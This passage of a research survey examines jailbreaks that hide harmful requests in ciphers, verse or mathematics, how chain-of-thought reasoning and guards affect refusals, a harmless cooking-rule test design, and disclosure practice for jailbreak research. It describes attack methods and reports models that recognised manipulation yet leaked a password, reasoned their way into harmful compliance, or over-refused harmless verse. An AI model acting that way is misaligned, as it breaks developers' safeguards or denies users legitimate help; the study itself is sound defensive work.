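Output checks offer another way round the theorem, because a hidden question can still lead to a readable answer. A guard can block plain instructions for something dangerous without decoding the prompt. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, including those that run for longer than the model, but it concerns replies whose harm is very hard to recognise. They note that output filters are trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Their example of a difficult case is a complex business plan that subtly recommends excluding certain customers. Someone without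 expertise who wants help with a weapon needs clear instructions, which are much easier to detect.

A reply is hard for an exchange classifier to judge when its meaning depends on a prompt the classifier cannot read. If Ana had hidden her note about the tomatoes in a puzzle that took the guard too long to solve, the guard would have both the note and the reply but would still find only gardening advice. A probe would have a better chance, because the model has to work out that the request is about a party before it can help plan it.

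## Models that reason about a request before answering

Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that receives an encoded request can decode it in this reasoning and then check the plain-language version, much as a guard can check the output of a separate decoder. But the reasoning may also let the model follow requests that it could not otherwise have read.

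### Teaching a model the text of the rules

In ordinary safety training, a model has to infer the developer's rules from many examples of good and bad replies. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that also teaches the model the text of the rules. OpenAI used it on its o-series reasoning models, in four steps:

1. It trained a model to reason and be helpful, using no safety data.
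2. It showed the model the relevant rules alongside each request, collected chains of thought that referred to those rules, and then deleted the rules from the prompts.
3. It fine-tuned the model on these examples, so that the model learned to recall the rules without seeing them.
4. It continued with reinforcement learning, using a second model that could read the rules to score the replies.

Suppose a bookshop's chatbot has a rule against giving away the endings of novels, and a customer asks for an ending in a message written backwards. A chatbot that learned only from examples may never have seen an example of refusing a backwards request. A chatbot that first writes the message out forwards then has an ordinary question about an ending, and the rule applies as usual. If this approach works in general, it fixes mismatched generalisation.

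OpenAI published an example in which o1 received an encoded request for help hiding from the police and an instruction not to print the decoded text. The model decoded the request in its chain of thought, concluded that the user was trying to trick it, and refused. On standard tests, o1 resisted jailbreaks better and refused fewer harmless requests than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. OpenAI says the training also generalised strongly to unfamiliar situations, but its announcement gives no separate figures for encoded or foreign-language requests.

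Some independent evidence supports this. *Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* reports that training models to reason from safety guidelines made them significantly more robust to unfamiliar attacks, whereas training on refusals alone taught them superficial shortcuts. Li, Sovrano and colleagues' adapted models also refused far more restated requests when they first had to write the requests out in plain English.

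The benefit may depend on the language in which the model reasons. BlueDot Impact's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small experiment in which safety reasoning learned in English did not simply carry over to other languages. It suggests that this is because models tend to reason in the language of the prompt, so a model trained on English reasoning has to apply its rules in a language in which it never practised them. Translating the chains of thought in the training examples seemed to help, but the model had only 1.5 billion parameters, and a larger one might not have needed the translations. The problem may be smaller for ciphers, since a model would normally decode them into a language it knows well.

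Many developers have used a cheaper version of the method, in which a strong reasoning model writes the examples and a weaker model learns from them. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, tried this with seven teacher models and six student models. The students learned to reason about safety but kept some unsafe behaviour from before the training. When a student gave an unsafe reply, it would often have given a safe one on another try, and its internal state during the unsafe reply was closer to that of the model before this training.

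Pathmanathan and Huang used this difference to choose among eight replies to each prompt, which cut attack success rates by a relative 28% to 35% on three sets of attacks. Scores also fell by 7.6% on arithmetic and 11.4% on general knowledge, a loss they call minimal but many developers would find hard to accept. The student models had at most 14 billion parameters, so these results may not apply to a large model that learns from its own reasoning, as OpenAI's did.

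### Thirty-two open models

The largest comparison of models with and without reasoning is *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, by Li, Zhen and colleagues at Huawei (2026). They tested 32 open models from 13 families, with 3 to 235 billion parameters. They used five sets of harmful requests, 56 jailbreak techniques and four further attacks that imitate the start of a model's own reasoning, making 4.6 million calls to the models in total. A guard model labelled each reply nine times, and the researchers used the majority label.

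The three safest models were GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B, all of which reason. Li, Zhen and colleagues say this shows that reasoning makes models significantly safer. The ranking is poor evidence for that, because the models also differ in their developers, training data and safety training. Gemma-3-27B, which does not reason, ranked in the top five. The most vulnerable models included the reasoning models that DeepSeek made by training other companies' models on the output of its R1 model.

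The ranking also uses each model's worst result on each set of requests. That result usually came from an attack that supplied the beginning of the model's reply, which many commercial services do not let users do. Reasoning did help against those attacks. On one set of requests, GPT-OSS-120B gave no unsafe replies with reasoning at its fuller setting, but 35.2% of its replies were unsafe at the faster setting.

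A better test of reasoning is to switch it on and off in the same model. Without the four additional attacks, ten models that allow this tended to be less safe with reasoning on. Here are the results for four of them on SorryBench, which includes many jailbreak techniques:

| Model | Reasoning off | Reasoning on, answer only | Reasoning on, answer or chain of thought |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-8B | 8.8% | 11.5% | 15.6% |
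| Qwen3-32B | 7.0% | 13.3% | 21.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.5% | 9.3% | 15.4% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 14.9% | 9.1% | 12.3% |
| Average | 9.3% | 10.8% | 16.3% |

The published comparison uses the last column, which counts a reply as unsafe if either the answer or the chain of thought is harmful. By that measure, reasoning raised the average rate of unsafe replies by 7 percentage points. If only the answer counts, the increase is 1.5 points, and GLM-4.5-Air improved considerably. The stricter measure makes sense for open models, whose users can read the chain of thought. For a service that hides it, the middle column is closer to what an attacker would get.

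The study includes only a few separate results for encoded inputs. Three techniques that used one standard encoding multiplied the attack success rate of Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, the second-safest model overall, by 4.4. Two of those techniques multiplied GPT-OSS-20B's rate by 4.1, but they also included other demands designed to discourage refusal, so the increase may be due as much to competing objectives as to the encoding. Multiples are also hard to interpret on their own, since a fourfold increase could be from 1% to 4% or from 20% to 80%. Still, a model that ranks near the top on average can be particularly vulnerable to encoded text.

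Training a model to reason can weaken its refusals. After Llama-3.1-70B was trained on DeepSeek's reasoning, the success rate of attacks on it rose from 7.9% to 58.6% in one test. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) found that models trained to reason only about harmless mathematics or code sometimes justified plainly harmful requests in their reasoning and then complied. Adding a small amount of safety reasoning to the training prevented this. So it seems to matter a great deal whether the developer taught the model to reason about safety, as OpenAI's method does directly.

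### Does the chain of thought change the decision?

A chain of thought that discusses a safety rule may have little effect on whether the model refuses. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (*Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, 2026) studied four open reasoning models, including GPT-OSS-20B. For each model, they trained a linear probe to predict refusal from the activations at the first token of the chain of thought, before any visible reasoning. Given one request that the model would refuse and one that it would answer, the probe ranked the refused request higher 84% to 95% of the time. The first token itself predicted almost nothing, so the information was in the model's internal state.

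They then cut off each chain of thought at various points and had the model write eight final answers from there. If *q* is the share of the eight that were refusals, the measure of disagreement is

4*q*(1 − *q*),

which is 1 for an even split and 0 if all eight agree. Eight coin tosses would average 0.875. With only the first fifth of the chain of thought, every model averaged less than 0.2. Seven answers against one would score 0.44, so in more than half of the cases all eight must have agreed.

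The reasoning may still have been useful, because a fifth of a long chain of thought can be a hundred words, which is enough to identify a request and recall a rule. Another test by Ri and colleagues gives stronger evidence against its usefulness. They sent each prompt 32 times with reasoning and 32 times without, and compared the majority outcomes. Between 70% and 97% of prompts had the same outcome either way. Where reasoning did change the outcome, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Three models became more compliant with both, and GPT-OSS-20B refused more of both. OpenAI had reported that o1 improved on both counts, but it compared o1 with different models rather than with o1 without reasoning.

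A model can recognize a manipulation attempt and still comply with it. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models with some external safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4, told to protect a password, wrote in its chain of thought that the user was attempting a well-known manipulation and that it should return nothing, then revealed the password. Overall, OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini resisted jailbreaks better than the Claude 4 models. But in one jailbreak test, the Claude models did better with reasoning switched off.

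Restated inputs might be an exception to Ri and colleagues' findings. A model that has to decode a cipher letter by letter does not have the request's content before it starts, so its decision can hardly depend on that content. The strange format could still determine the decision early, which would produce over-refusal. Applying their probe to harmless and harmful requests in the same cipher would show whether the decision comes early from the format or only after decoding.

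A model that has to decode a request may also reason less about safety. *RAPO* (2026) measured how much of the chain of thought concerned safety and found that the share fell as attacks became more complex. In one set of attacks, the share was 27.9% when the model refused and 15.7% when the attack succeeded. This is only a correlation, and it is probably inflated, because once a chain of thought reaches a decision to refuse, the rest of it will naturally cover the reasons.

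### Noticing more and decoding more

The most direct evidence on ciphers comes from older models. *Three Minds, One Legend* (2025) reports that reasoning may have helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the simplest encoded requests, but that it raised the attack success rate on all the harder ones, to a peak above 65%.

A little arithmetic shows how reasoning could have both effects. Leaving aside guards and useless answers,

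attack success rate = share decoded × share of decoded requests answered.

Here is an invented example in which reasoning halves the share of decoded requests that a model answers, from 50% to 25%:

| Encoding | Reasoning | Decoded | Answered if decoded | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Easy | Off | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Easy | On | 100% | 25% | 25% |
| Hard | Off | 20% | 50% | 10% |
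| Hard | On | 80% | 25% | 20% |

Reasoning makes the model safer on the easy encoding, which it could already read. On the hard encoding, reasoning doubles the attack success rate because the model decodes more requests, even though it refuses a larger share of those it decodes. Reasoning therefore lowers the attack success rate only if it reduces compliance with decoded requests by a larger factor than it increases decoding.

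This suggests that reasoning should help most with inputs a model can read without it, such as verse, and least with ciphers it can barely decode. It also suggests that the danger from better decoding is partly temporary. Once a model can read nearly everything without reasoning, better decoding should no longer offset any improvement in refusal that reasoning brings. The model's answers will also be better by then, as Zhu and colleagues found, so the requests that get through will matter more.

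Results for newer models are mixed. The updated version of *When "Competency" in Reasoning Opens the Door to Vulnerability* (2024) reports that the success rate of attacks on GPT-5 rose from 0% to only 8% as encodings became more complex. Yet GPT-5 answered about a quarter of the HarmBench requests that Zhang and colleagues restated as mathematics, and Gemini 3 Flash failed on far more of Li, Sovrano and colleagues' restated requests than Claude 4 Sonnet did. None of these comparisons switched reasoning on and off, so they don't isolate its effect. Developers could supply the missing numbers in their system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models, but few if any of the 2026 cards seem to report encoded requests separately.

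In agents, the effect of reasoning depends on where the attack comes from. *Risky-Bench* (2026) found that reasoning made all four agents it compared more vulnerable to attacks hidden in code or in the output of tools. Harmful instructions from the user are closer to the requests discussed here, and for these the effect varied by model. With reasoning, the success rate of attacks on Kimi-K2 fell by 2 to 16 points across three kinds of task.

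### Refusing to decode and refusing to help

Suppose a forum moderator asks a model to decode a message found on the forum. If the message is a threat, the moderator needs to know, and a model that refuses as soon as it recognises the threat protects nobody. But if the message contains instructions for making a weapon, decoding it would produce those instructions.

Maskey and colleagues use this difference to distinguish two kinds of safety. Refusal safety is a model's ability to refuse harmful instructions. Generation safety is its ability to keep harmful content out of its output, even when the task, such as decoding, is legitimate. They argue that when a model detects a harmful instruction in a decoding task, it should continue with caution instead of refusing at once.

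To measure generation safety, the researchers asked models to decode the beginnings of harmful replies as well as harmful requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet recovered 51% of the replies exactly and 46% of the requests. By the researchers' standard, it should have held back more on the replies, because requests are usually safe to decode. They prefer the pattern of GPT-4o mini, which recovered 18% of the replies and 19% of the requests, but a one-point difference means very little. The replies were also mostly opening lines with no real instructions, so decoding one would have done little harm.

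The same study tested several checks around GPT-4o. The table gives the share of texts that came out exactly right, averaged over the four easier encodings:

| Check | Harmless passages | Harmful requests | Harmful replies |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 48% | 42% | 47% |
| Filter for improbable text, before the model | 26% | 23% | 24% |
| Llama Guard, before the model | 48% | 41% | 48% |
| Llama Guard, after the model | 49% | 5% | 12% |
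| GPT-4o reviewing its own reply | 48% | 6% | 2% |

The filter for improbable text sharply reduced correct decoding in two of the encodings, for both harmless and harmful passages, and made little difference in the other two. Llama Guard blocked almost nothing when it checked the encoded prompt. When it checked the decoded output, it blocked most of the harmful text and none of the harmless passages, so a guard that cannot read a cipher can still work if it checks text the model has decoded. It also blocked nearly all of the harmful requests, which the forum moderator would have had a good reason to see.

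This protection works only if the model writes the decoded text where the guard can read it. In OpenAI's example, the user had told o1 not to do that, and the decoded request appeared only in the chain of thought. A guard that also read the chain of thought would have received the request in plain words.

Maskey and colleagues tested no reasoning models, so their results don't show whether reasoning makes the distinction easier. It should, because a model can decode a message and then consider who might be asking and why before it answers. But models that are better at decoding messages may also refuse more often. In the earlier cipher study that later tested GPT-5, GPT-4o was most over-cautious with the encodings it decoded best. To find out whether reasoning helps, researchers could give a model coded messages that are unpleasant but safe to reveal, such as insults, and compare how often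 it decodes them with reasoning on and off.

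## Testing and reporting without releasing working attacks

Most studies of restated inputs sent real harmful requests to models, so the researchers had prompts and replies they might not want to publish. They could answer some of the same questions by telling a model to refuse a harmless subject, as Nikolić and colleagues did with mathematics when they measured the jailbreak tax. A similar design can show whether a model that refuses a request in plain words also refuses it in a restated form.

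### A test about cooking

Suppose the forbidden subject is cooking and the restated form is verse. The test has five steps:

1. Write 100 cooking questions with checkable answers, such as how many minutes it takes to hard-boil an egg, and put each one into verse.
2. Do the same with 100 permitted questions about other subjects.
3. Send both versions of every question to the model with no special rule, and count the correct answers. This measures ability.
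4. Tell the model to refuse all requests for help with cooking and to answer everything else, then send every question again.
5. Count how many cooking questions the model answers and how many permitted ones it refuses, in each form.

Li and colleagues also measured ability and refusal in both forms, but they mostly used exam questions to measure ability and harmful requests to measure refusal. The same cooking questions can measure both.

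Some of the permitted questions should look forbidden. *WildGuard* (2024) gives the example of how to smash a ball in tennis, which sounds violent but is harmless. An equivalent here might be how to grill a witness in court. The permitted and forbidden questions should also match in length, and the plain and restated versions should come with the same instructions.

Whoever labels the replies needs a rule for borderline cases. When Yin and colleagues tested their defence on harmless requests, they counted a reply as an answer if it gave useful help, even with warnings, and as a refusal if it was polite but empty. A test of restated inputs needs a third label for replies that show the model did not understand, because these also give no useful help and could otherwise be counted as refusals.

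Here are invented results for four models. Each cell gives the number out of 100 in plain words, then in verse:

| Model | Cooking questions answered correctly, no rule | Cooking questions answered despite the rule | Permitted questions refused under the rule |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 98 → 12 | 3 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| B | 98 → 90 | 3 → 48 | 2 → 3 |
| C | 98 → 90 | 3 → 4 | 2 → 61 |
| D | 98 → 90 | 3 → 5 | 2 → 4 |

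Model A failed to decode the verse. It answered only two of the forbidden questions in that form, but it could answer only 12 correctly even when nothing stopped it, so the result is very weak evidence about its refusals.

Model B failed to refuse many forbidden questions when they were written in verse. It answered 48 of the roughly 90 it could handle in that form, or 53%, compared with about 3% in plain words. Verse lowered its ability by 8 points but raised the number of forbidden answers by 45.

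Model C over-refused. It turned down 61 harmless poems about other things, so it seems to have refused verse in general rather than cooking. Only Model D applied the rule correctly in both forms. A test with only forbidden requests would have rated A, C and D about equally safe.

Real models will usually have a mixture of these problems. If a model's correct answers fell from 98 to 60, its forbidden answers rose from 3 to 20 and its refusals of permitted questions rose from 2 to 25, it would have all three. The researcher should therefore report the three gaps separately instead of combining them into a single score. With 100 questions, Model B's 45-point rise has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and the difference between 4 and 5 forbidden answers is too small to be meaningful.

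Counting correct answers can also understate how well a model decodes the input, as it did in Li and colleagues' tests with inserted characters. An easy safeguard is to ask the model, with no rule in force, to rewrite each poem as a plain question.

The researcher also has to decide whether to put the rule in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the conversation starts, or to train it into the model. If the rule is in the system prompt, it is part of the model's input every time, so the test mostly measures how well the model follows instructions. Fine-tuning the model to refuse plain-language cooking questions takes more work but is closer to real safety training. It also tests mismatched generalisation more directly, because the model has to extend a learned refusal to a form in which it was never trained to refuse.

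### What cooking cannot stand in for

A model that answers forbidden cooking questions when they are written in verse might still refuse a poem asking about weapons. Developers put far more effort into protections on dangerous subjects than anyone will put into a rule about recipes, and some protections cover only those subjects. For example, the OpenAI filter that blocked some prompts in the mathematical study by Zhang and colleagues would never block a question about eggs. A cooking test could therefore make a commercial product look weaker than it is.

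The error can also go the other way. A model might follow a simple rule about cooking however a request is expressed, yet still answer restated requests about a topic such as fraud, where the line between permitted and forbidden is much harder to draw.

Even among real hazards, test results for one are a poor guide to results for another. When Bisconti and colleagues put the AILuminate requests into verse, the rate of unsafe replies rose by 44.7 percentage points for requests about privacy but by only 24.6 for sexual content. A test that replaces real hazards with a single harmless subject cannot reproduce that variation or show how much damage an answer would do.

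The test is better suited to comparisons within one model, such as comparing verse with mathematics, or a guard before and after retraining. Researchers would still have to confirm the important results with real harmful requests, but they could use fewer of them and test them privately.

Even harmless questions can be unsafe to publish. If a researcher finds an unusually effective way to restate requests, readers can learn the method from a hundred restated recipes as well as from restated crimes. The risk is small for ordinary verse, which everyone knows how to write. Bisconti and colleagues printed a short poem about a baker and a layered cake in place of the attack poems, and it could be used in the cooking test unchanged.

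### What researchers have released

Zhang and colleagues published their code, their scripts for encoding requests and their results, and printed the instructions for restating requests in an appendix. The main text does not mention notifying the models' developers. Li and colleagues also published their code.

Bisconti and colleagues withheld their attack poems because they believed people could easily replicate them. Farrant (2025) reports in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows* that the researchers contacted all the companies involved before publication and offered them the full dataset. Only Anthropic had replied by then, saying it was reviewing the study. eWeek's *AI’s Safety Barriers Undermined by Poetic Jailbreaks* reports that Meta declined to comment.

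In an interview quoted in Futurism's *Under Wraps*, Matteo Prandi, one of the researchers, called the poems too dangerous to release but also described them as something "that almost everybody can do". If almost anyone can write such a poem, keeping 20 of them secret protects very little, although it does avoid giving attackers the ones that work best.

In January 2026 the same lab withheld the prompts and replies from its study of harmful requests hidden in stories and offered access case by case. By April it had chosen to publish the dataset for its new benchmark of literary styles. Prandi said that the lab had contacted developers about the benchmark and received no response, so the researchers "decided to make them respond" by releasing the data, according to PC Gamer's *AI is 10 to 20 times more likely to help you build*. The public set has 3,600 prompts. Inspect Evals' *AHB*, a page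 in a UK government library of AI tests, gives instructions for running one fixed version of the benchmark.

The researchers reversed their position because they had lost patience with the companies. A difference in risk does not easily explain the reversal, since the new prompts also cover weapons and other serious crimes, and there are far more of them.

*ADVERSA* (2026), a study of longer conversations with models, describes the general strategies that succeeded but withholds the exact prompts, which other researchers can request. Its author notified no developers because the strategies were already widely known. That is a reasonable basis for the decision, but a developer may know about a type of attack without knowing that its latest model is vulnerable to it.

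### The case for publishing

One argument for openness is that companies should not be the only judges of their own products. AI Now Institute's *ChatGPT safety systems can be bypassed to get weapons instructions* quotes Sarah Myers West, a co-executive director of the institute, as saying that companies "can't be left to do their own homework". She argued for outside scrutiny and thorough testing before release, which do not necessarily require publishing the prompts.

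Openness also helps people find mistakes. In their paper on the April benchmark, Galisai and colleagues report success rates of 3.84% for plain requests and 55.14% for restated ones, but an overall rate of 55.75%. No average of the first two figures can be higher than 55.14%, so at least one of the three is wrong or covers different data. The discrepancy is tiny, but outsiders can now run the prompts and look for larger ones. Nobody can do that with the 20 poems, which was one of Queiroz's complaints about the earlier study.

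Readers can do a lot of checking with detailed results alone. For example, they can use Zhang and colleagues' table of success rates to compare full mathematical restatement with added notation on the same four models, without seeing any of the prompts.

Prandi argues for publishing mainly because it helps get flaws fixed. But a private report already gives a developer what it needs to start a fix, so publication adds only pressure, which may sometimes be necessary. The Irish Times' *Fooling AI with poetry* (2026), first published by The New York Times, describes a way around Claude's safeguards that was still unfixed weeks after the security company LayerX reported it to Anthropic.

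But Anthropic may have had a reason not to block the method, which relied on telling Claude that an attack on a computer network was an authorised test. Blocking it could have stopped companies from testing their own defences. If that was the reason, publishing the method would not have made it easier to decide whether to block it.

Organizations can also withhold results for reasons unrelated to safety. In October 2024, around 40 researchers spent two days testing AI systems in an exercise run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology with the company Humane Intelligence. They found 139 new ways past the safeguards. The Decoder reported that the results were never published, apparently for political reasons.

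### The case for withholding

The obvious argument for withholding working attacks is that attackers can reuse whatever researchers publish. Dance reports in *A.I. Bots Told Scientists How to Make Biological Weapons* that Kevin Esvelt, a genetic engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gave The New York Times several of his chatbot conversations about biological weapons but considered others too dangerous to share.

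Esvelt was worried about the models' answers, which are more dangerous than the prompts and easier to leave out of a report. A reader can evaluate a success rate without seeing instructions for a weapon. If outsiders need to check the judge's labels, the researchers can show the replies privately to a few people.

The argument is weaker for prompts. Some people who discover jailbreaks already keep them private to stop companies from fixing them, so attackers may have methods that defenders have never seen. Anyone who can download an open model also has little need for an attack prompt, because tools can now remove its refusals altogether. The Irish Times quotes Noam Schwartz, chief executive of the AI security company Alice, as saying that a person can do this from a phone.

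Published prompts therefore matter most for commercial services, which their developers can still repair. This seems to favour a delay over permanent secrecy. Researchers would tell the developer, allow time for a fix, and then publish the general method and the results. For the most dangerous subjects, there may never be a good enough reason to publish working prompts.

### Hidden test sets, bounties and private access

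Publishing test requests also makes them less useful for testing. Prandi told PC Gamer that developers train models on public collections of harmful requests. Models may then refuse those requests partly because they have seen them before, which would make the models look safer on the plain-language baseline than they are. If developers also train on the 3,600 public prompts, models should become safer against those styles, but the benchmark will gradually stop measuring how well refusal carries over to new ones.

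MLCommons avoids this by keeping its jailbreak attacks secret, but outsiders then cannot tell exactly what the results cover. Dividing the prompts at random into a public set and a hidden set would partly solve this problem, because outsiders could see from the public set what kind of material the hidden set contains. A model that does much better on the public set was probably trained on it.

Bug bounties give testers a reason to report attacks privately. After the bounty programme for its first classifiers, Anthropic published the number of participants, the hours they spent and how many questions the best attacks got the model to answer. Those figures are useful to outsiders, but the company sets the questions, decides what counts as a success and chooses what to publish.

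People who test commercial models outside such programmes risk being banned, because companies monitor their services for accounts that break their terms, and a researcher who sends hundreds of harmful requests looks a lot like an attacker. Some researchers have therefore asked for a "safe harbour", a promise that companies will not sue or ban people who test in good faith and report what they find. Researchers who send only harmless requests, such as asking for recipes in verse, would have little need for this protection.

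Government testers can get much more access to the system. In 2025, OpenAI gave the UK AI Security Institute unreleased versions of its safeguards, models without guardrails, internal policy guidance and access to its safety monitors, according to CyberScoop. Anthropic gave US and UK government researchers access to its models and to its classifiers for detecting jailbreaks.

This access makes the tests more informative as well as more convenient. A model without guardrails, like the model with no cooking rule, shows what the system could do if nothing stopped it. Testers with access to the separate safeguards can also see which layer blocked a request, which outside testers usually have to guess.

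The institute can then share the details with the developer and publish general lessons, such as its advice to monitor patterns across many requests.

The US Government Accountability Office, which examines federal programmes for Congress, publishes even less detail. Its *Malicious Use of Generative AI* describes types of attack in a few sentences each. In one, the attacker moves towards a harmful request in small, innocent-looking steps. In another, two or more AI systems work together to reword a request until it gets through. Legislators can learn from these descriptions what kinds of attack exist, but a researcher could not use them to repeat a test.

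### What a report can safely contain

A research paper can report much more than the GAO did without printing a working attack. The most important figures are the success rates for each model and each form of input, alongside the plain-language baseline for the same requests. Bisconti and colleagues gave both for the AILuminate requests, but not for their hand-written poems.

Tables that show which models and subjects are most vulnerable help attackers a little. The risk seems acceptable, since an attacker could learn much the same by trying a few prompts.

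The report should also give the exact model versions and test dates. Zhang and colleagues list unclear versioning as a limitation of their study, because a company can change the model behind a name without telling anyone. A later researcher who gets a different result then cannot tell whether the model changed or the first result was wrong.

Papers can also report how often the judge agreed with human labelers without revealing the attacks. Bisconti and colleagues described this agreement only as strong. A percentage would have been more useful, ideally with separate figures for prose and verse, since the judges may make different mistakes on each.

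The figure most often missing is how often models refuse harmless requests restated in the same form as the attacks. Neither the mathematical study nor the verse study reports it, so a low attack success rate in either could come from a model that, like C in the cooking test, refuses harmless requests too. A hundred harmless poems, of which Bisconti and colleagues had already written one, would have been enough for a rough estimate.
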